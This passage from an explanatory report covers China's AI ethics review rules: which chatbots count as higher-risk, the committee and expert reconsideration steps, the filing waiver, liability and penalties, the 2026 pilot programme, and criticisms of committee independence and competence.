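The committee first has to decide whether the reconsideration list covers the chatbot. China's rules on online services use an expression similar to the list's, "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", to determine which services must file their algorithms with the authorities. Wang and Yang, lawyers who advise on these filings, find in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* that officials interpret the expression broadly, and suggest that any service providing information to the public may qualify. The list's wording is not identical, but a cautious committee would treat the chatbot as covered.

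Five members attend the first meeting. Three are ready to approve the project, but two object that the emergency plan does not deal with false answers during a natural disaster. Three votes are not enough, and all five agree to send the project back for changes. At a second meeting, four of the five vote for the revised plan. The company then applies to the provincial department, where four of five experts support the committee's opinion.

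| Step | Who must act | Time limit | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and application | Project lead | Before work starts | 25 May |
| Acceptance and choice of procedure | Committee | None | 1 June |
| Preliminary approval | Committee members, by vote | 30 days from acceptance | 28 June |
| Application for reconsideration | Work unit | None | 3 July |
| Expert opinion | Provincial department and its panel | 30 days from receiving the application | 2 August |
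| Final decision | Committee | None after the expert opinion | 5 August |
| Registration of the project | Work unit | 30 days from approval | 4 September |
| Reports of changed risks | Project lead | Promptly | Throughout the project |
| Follow-up review | Committee | Generally every six months at most | 5 February |
| Annual reports on the committee and listed projects | Work unit | 31 March | 31 March |

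The company waits a little over two months from acceptance to the final decision. Listed projects need follow-up twice as often as others and have to go through both reviews again if their risks change significantly. In an emergency, the committee would normally have 36 hours for its review. Under the 2023 Measures, the 72-hour total includes the expert panel's review, so the panel would have about 36 hours.

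### When the second review is unnecessary

The chatbot company might not need the expert panel. Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures lets a project skip expert reconsideration if it meets two conditions. The project must be subject to registration, filing or licensing rules in an area such as generative AI, recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis (using AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video), and those rules must already cover compliance with ethical requirements. In its explanation, MIIT presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

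A public chatbot clearly falls within those areas. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, generative AI products need an algorithm filing with the central Cyberspace Administration and a service filing with its provincial office.

It is less clear whether these filings check ethics in the way Article 26 requires. Zhong Lun points out that Article 7 of the rules on recommendation algorithms and Article 7 of those on deep synthesis both require providers to have a system for ethics review. Geopolitechs reports that companies must also submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, though none of the 37 articles of the 2026 AI Measures contains that requirement. By contrast, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes ethics review as a duty beyond providers' filing obligations. An official who confirms that a company has a working committee also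 may not have examined the committee's decision about this chatbot, as an expert panel would.

Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, write in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the waiver is for those who have completed a filing that includes ethics review. But the list covers the development of a system, while companies file a service shortly before offering it to the public. A company building its first chatbot would therefore have no completed filing to rely on when development begins. The wording of Article 26 also supports a more generous reading, in which the waiver applies to any project subject to a filing regime with ethical requirements. That reading better fits MIIT's aim of relieving companies, but it could mean that nobody outside the company examines the ethics of the project until the system is nearly finished.

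The waiver removes only the expert panel. The project lead must still apply to the committee, which must review the project. Because the chatbot remains on the list, the company also has to register it, and the committee has to follow up on it every six months.

If the authorities accept the filings as a substitute, most commercial chatbots and recommendation systems will avoid the second review, although they are the most obvious examples of systems that can influence public opinion. The panels would then deal mainly with the other two categories, such as autonomous systems in dangerous settings, unless another licence already covers their ethics. They would also review influential models that are never offered to the public, because the rules on generative AI do not apply to them. For example, a university studying how a chatbot changes people's political views would have no filing to rely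 on and would need the experts' approval.

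## Who is liable for a violation, and how the rules work in practice

### Reporting and investigating a violation

Under Article 46 of the 2023 Measures, any organisation or individual may report a suspected violation to the work unit running the project, or to the provincial department or central ministry that supervises it. Ethics committees must accept complaints and help to investigate them. Under Article 31 of the 2026 AI Measures, work units and authorities are to set up reporting channels.

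Neither article protects the person who reports, such as an engineer who reports a skipped ethics review, and the measures contain no equivalent to Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), that article requires departments that receive reports of threats to cybersecurity to keep the whistleblower's details secret and protect their lawful rights.

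Article 47 of the 2023 Measures lists the violations that can lead to penalties:

- obtaining approval by fraud, or forging or altering review documents
- starting a project without the required approval
- carrying out a project on the higher-risk list without passing both the ethics review and expert reconsideration
- going beyond the scope that the committee approved
- interfering with or obstructing a review

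The five specific violations all concern procedure, and a final item covers any other breach of the measures. If a team gets approval for a recruitment model, follows its plan, and the model turns out to favour men, the team has committed none of the five. The authorities could still invoke the Progress Law's ban on research that violates scientific ethics, but they would have to show that the work itself was unethical, which is harder than showing that an approval is missing.

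The list applies to work units and to their scientific and technical personnel. If a project lead starts training a model before the committee has voted, the authorities can penalise the lead, the company or both. Anyone who causes damage is also liable under civil law, and anyone whose conduct amounts to a crime faces prosecution.

Under Article 48, committee members can themselves be penalised for falsifying material to help a project through, for favouritism or abuse of power, and for neglecting their duties. Voting in good faith for a project that later causes harm is not one of these violations, but voting without reading the application may count as neglect.

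The employer investigates its own staff first. If the suspect is the employer or the person in charge of it, under Article 49 the case goes to the government department above the employer or, if there is none, to the provincial science department. Most private companies' cases would probably go to the provincial department. Provincial departments and ministries also handle major cases, and for publicly funded projects, the body managing the funds organises the investigation.

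This order can put an ordinary developer at a disadvantage. Suppose a middle manager tells an engineer to begin work before the review is over. The exception in Article 49 seems to cover heads of organisations but not middle managers, so the company would investigate both the manager and the engineer, and may find it convenient to conclude that the engineer acted alone.

### What an individual can lose

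Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures refers to four national laws for penalties: the Progress Law, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Only the Progress Law penalises unethical research as such.

Under Article 112 of that law, the authorities order anyone whose research violates scientific ethics to correct it. If the project has received public funds or made illegal gains, they end it, recover the funds and confiscate the gains. In serious cases they publicise the violation and ban the offender for a set period from publicly funded research and from applying for permits for related activities. The people directly responsible also face penalties and sanctions. Under Article 107, the authorities record serious breaches of the rules for managing research in a national database of research dishonesty.

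The two English versions of Article 112 differ on who can order a correction. In China Daily's version, only the government department can, while CSET's translation adds the work unit that employs the researcher. CSET's version fits better with the 2023 Measures, under which the employer investigates first.

Article 112 sets no amount for a fine. It expressly provides for fines for fabricating research results, but for ethics violations it refers only to "administrative penalties". Its most serious named sanctions would therefore hurt a university researcher who depends on state grants much more than an engineer at a company that takes no public money. Under Article 97, managers at publicly funded universities, institutes and enterprises are not responsible for a decision that goes wrong in the course of innovation if they took reasonable care, supervised the work properly and made no illegal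 profit.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, which came into force on 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fines for companies, as Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains. For individuals, fines under the articles most relevant to AI companies range from RMB 10,000 to RMB 1 million (about $1,500 to $147,000).

| Conduct | Article | What an individual may face |
|---|---|---|
| Research that violates scientific ethics | Progress Law, 112 | Orders to correct it and confiscation of illegal gains; in serious cases, publicity and temporary bans from public funding and permits |
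| Failing to protect a network, where the operator refuses to correct the failure or harm follows | Cybersecurity Law, 61 | RMB 10,000–100,000; RMB 50,000–200,000 for severe consequences, such as a large data leak; RMB 200,000–1,000,000 for exceptionally severe ones |
| Installing malicious programs or leaving security defects unrepaired, on the same conditions | Cybersecurity Law, 62 | RMB 10,000–100,000 for the person in charge; the higher fines in Article 61 if the consequences are severe |
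| Failing to stop the spread of banned information, in serious cases | Cybersecurity Law, 69 | RMB 50,000–200,000; RMB 200,000–1,000,000 for exceptionally severe consequences |
| Hacking, or supplying tools made for it | Cybersecurity Law, 66 | Up to 15 days' detention, a fine of RMB 50,000–1,000,000, and a five-year ban from key network and security jobs |

In the first three Cybersecurity Law rows, the company has the duty, but the employees directly responsible for the failure face the fine. The rule on hacking applies directly to individuals. A developer who builds an AI tool specifically for breaking into networks could face detention regardless of what an ethics committee decided. A criminal penalty would extend the five-year job ban to life.

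None of these fines applies to skipping an ethics review. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI, but no penalty in the law refers to that article. A company that skips the review but runs a secure network has broken the measures and the Progress Law, though its staff don't face the fines in the table. If its chatbot then leaks users' conversations, the fines can apply because of the leak. The other two laws that Article 32 names protect data and personal information, so liability under them also depends on how the team handled data.

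### The He Jiankui case

China's best-known prosecution of a researcher over ethics relied on criminal law rather than ethics rules. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him RMB 3 million for illegal medical practice (*feifa xingyi*, 非法行医), the crime of practising medicine without a doctor's qualification.

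The court also found that He's group had forged ethics review documents, but the conviction was for practising medicine without a qualification. The case predates both sets of measures and the revised Progress Law. Today the forgery would itself be a violation under Article 47, and the penalties would not depend on whether the researcher needed a medical qualification.

The case is a poor guide to what an AI developer risks. Writing software doesn't require a medical qualification, so a developer who forged a committee's approval could not ordinarily be convicted of the crime that sent He to prison. Article 47 creates no crime, so prosecutors would have to find an applicable offence elsewhere in the criminal law. If they found none, the developer would face the administrative penalties described above.

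### The 2026 pilot programme

The 2026 AI Measures were weeks old when MIIT announced, on 9 May, a pilot programme to test how authorities could apply them. The pilot was to run from 1 June to 30 November in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each province nominated one or two cities and had until 20 May to submit its plans.

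MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the programme as requiring companies and research institutions to carry out reviews. The measures already required these reviews, and the pilot mainly tested the supporting structures, such as committees, service centres and expert panels. The plans also included more than five technical standards, a database of ethics risk cases and trials of certification for companies' ethics management. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) adds regular ethics courses and a national risk-monitoring network, and lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the problems that prompted the programme.

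Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews during the six months. Three reviews are enough to find out whether a panel can meet the 30-day deadline, but too few to show how panels treat different kinds of system. MIIT offered recognition, funding and favourable policies to regions that performed well. These rewards encourage local officials to take part, but could also lead them to report smooth reviews rather than difficult ones.

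On 26 August, Xin Guobin, a vice minister of MIIT, told a press conference that several cities "are being organized" to carry out reviews and related services (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). His statement confirms that the pilot was under way but does not show that the cities had completed reviews, and he did not describe any project that a committee had changed or rejected.

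### Company committees and a national society

Some companies have set up their own ethics committees. Soul App, a Chinese social platform that offers conversations with AI characters, set one up on 23 June 2026. The committee is responsible for assessing new technologies and products before release, training staff and handling ethical incidents, according to The Paper's report, *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). Its outside members include specialists in internet governance, ethics and research on young people. One of them, Fang Shishi of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, argued that users' dependence on AI companions is partly a social problem, because people with too little support elsewhere may rely on them more.

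Tao Ming, Soul App's chief technology officer, chairs the committee. Tao has technical knowledge and the authority to have a product changed, but will often be judging work from departments that Tao controls. The 2023 Measures require members to withdraw when they have a conflict of interest, and a strict reading would keep Tao out of many decisions. The article is promotional and does not mention the Measures, so it is unclear whether the company intends the committee to carry out the legally required reviews.

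An earlier case gives reason for caution about such announcements. In 2021 MERICS found that Megvii, a facial recognition company, was one of the few Chinese AI firms with an ethics committee. But one of the foreign members Megvii had listed said he had never joined, and MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything.

China established a national science and technology ethics society on 27 November 2026, as the 2022 Opinions had called for. Its first president, the computer scientist Mei Hong, said it would link the sciences with the humanities, work on ethical norms, give professional advice and support training, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). The authorities keep the power to punish violations, but both sets of measures allow scientific societies to write detailed norms and guidelines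 for reviews in their fields, so the new society's work could reach practitioners through their employers' committees.

### Can a committee be independent of the employer?

An ethics committee has to judge projects from which its own work unit hopes to profit, and that unit appoints the committee's members and pays its costs. Most members may also be colleagues of the project lead or work for the manager who wants the product released.

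To limit this pressure, the measures require that the committee be allowed to work independently and that it include outside members, and they provide for expert reconsideration. Anyone who obstructs a review also risks a penalty.

These safeguards are weakest for ordinary projects. The 2023 Measures do not set a minimum share of outside members, and a single outsider can never block a project under the two-thirds rule. At a meeting of five, for example, four colleagues can approve a project over the outsider's objection. Expert reconsideration is a stronger check because a government department chooses the panel, but it applies only to listed projects, and the waiver for services already regulated elsewhere may exempt many of those. For all other projects, the independence of the review depends largely on whether the employer wants an independent review.

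### Do the criteria serve the state?

Another criticism is that ethics review protects the government as much as the public. According to CSET's summary, the 2025 draft of the AI measures requires committees to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". MERICS argued in 2021 that the Party puts state control and political security above individual rights, and that genuine concern for AI ethics coexists with the use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling.

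The six published criteria give this view limited support, since none of them mentions the Party or political loyalty. Many are also sensible engineering requirements, such as keeping logs and preparing for failures. MIIT's official explanation says the rules adapt general science ethics review to AI. CSET's phrase comes from one sentence in a short introduction rather than an argued analysis. The MERICS report is older than both sets of measures, so it cannot be a criticism of their criteria.

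The state's aims are easier to see in the rules on which projects need review. A project falls under the measures if it could harm "public order", and systems that can mobilise public opinion are on the higher-risk list. Such systems can do real harm, for example by spreading panic during a disaster, but the wording also lets officials treat political criticism as an ethical risk.

The hardest case would be a project that the state wants, such as facial recognition for the police. Under the criteria, a committee could object to biased results or poor privacy protection, or it could find that the system's social value outweighs those harms. The measures do not specify whether the harms or the social value should prevail. MERICS noted that China's data rules restrict companies but leave the government almost free to use personal data for public security. A committee inside a company that sells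 to the police would have little reason to be stricter than the law.

### Are the reviewers competent?

Chinese experts have publicly complained about the quality of ethics committees, particularly in medicine. In August 2026 Liu Junrong, who heads a humanities and social science institute at Guangzhou Medical University, said that institutions' ethics committees varied widely in ability. Members may understand ethics but not know enough about a new technology such as brain–computer interfaces. Liu wants committees to include specialists in the relevant field, or at least to hire independent advisers.

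Liu also warned against hospitals simply accepting one another's decisions. A leading hospital may be able to manage the risks of a study that would endanger patients elsewhere, so Liu recommended that at least two members at each participating hospital check a risky study for themselves. The 2026 AI Measures permit mutual recognition between partners in joint AI projects without requiring such a check.

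The remarks concern medical review, but there is little reason to expect AI committees to do better at first. Reviewers need technical evidence to judge whether a model is fair or robust, and the tools for producing it are lacking. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) lists inadequate technical means, incomplete standards and a shortage of professional governance tools among the problems AI companies face. Wei Yiming, an industry expert whom Yao interviewed, wants companies and universities to develop such tools, including methods for explaining AI decisions and detecting deepfakes.

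The measures require committee members to take regular training and work units to train their staff. The state is to promote certification of committees, but work units can choose whether to seek it. Organisations without enough expertise can use a service centre.

AI may also save reviewers some time. Liu Yao, who runs the research office at a hospital of the University of Science and Technology of China, said it can already find inconsistencies between documents, such as a study plan for 20 participants and a consent form that mentions 200. Liu Yao would still leave the decision to human experts, because judging whether a project's benefits justify its risks takes more than comparing documents.

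Service centres are probably the most useful remedy for small companies, which may review too few projects to gain experience. A centre that reviews many projects can compare them and learn from mistakes. But centres need the same specialists in AI, ethics and law as committees and expert panels, so new centres alone will not relieve a shortage of qualified people.
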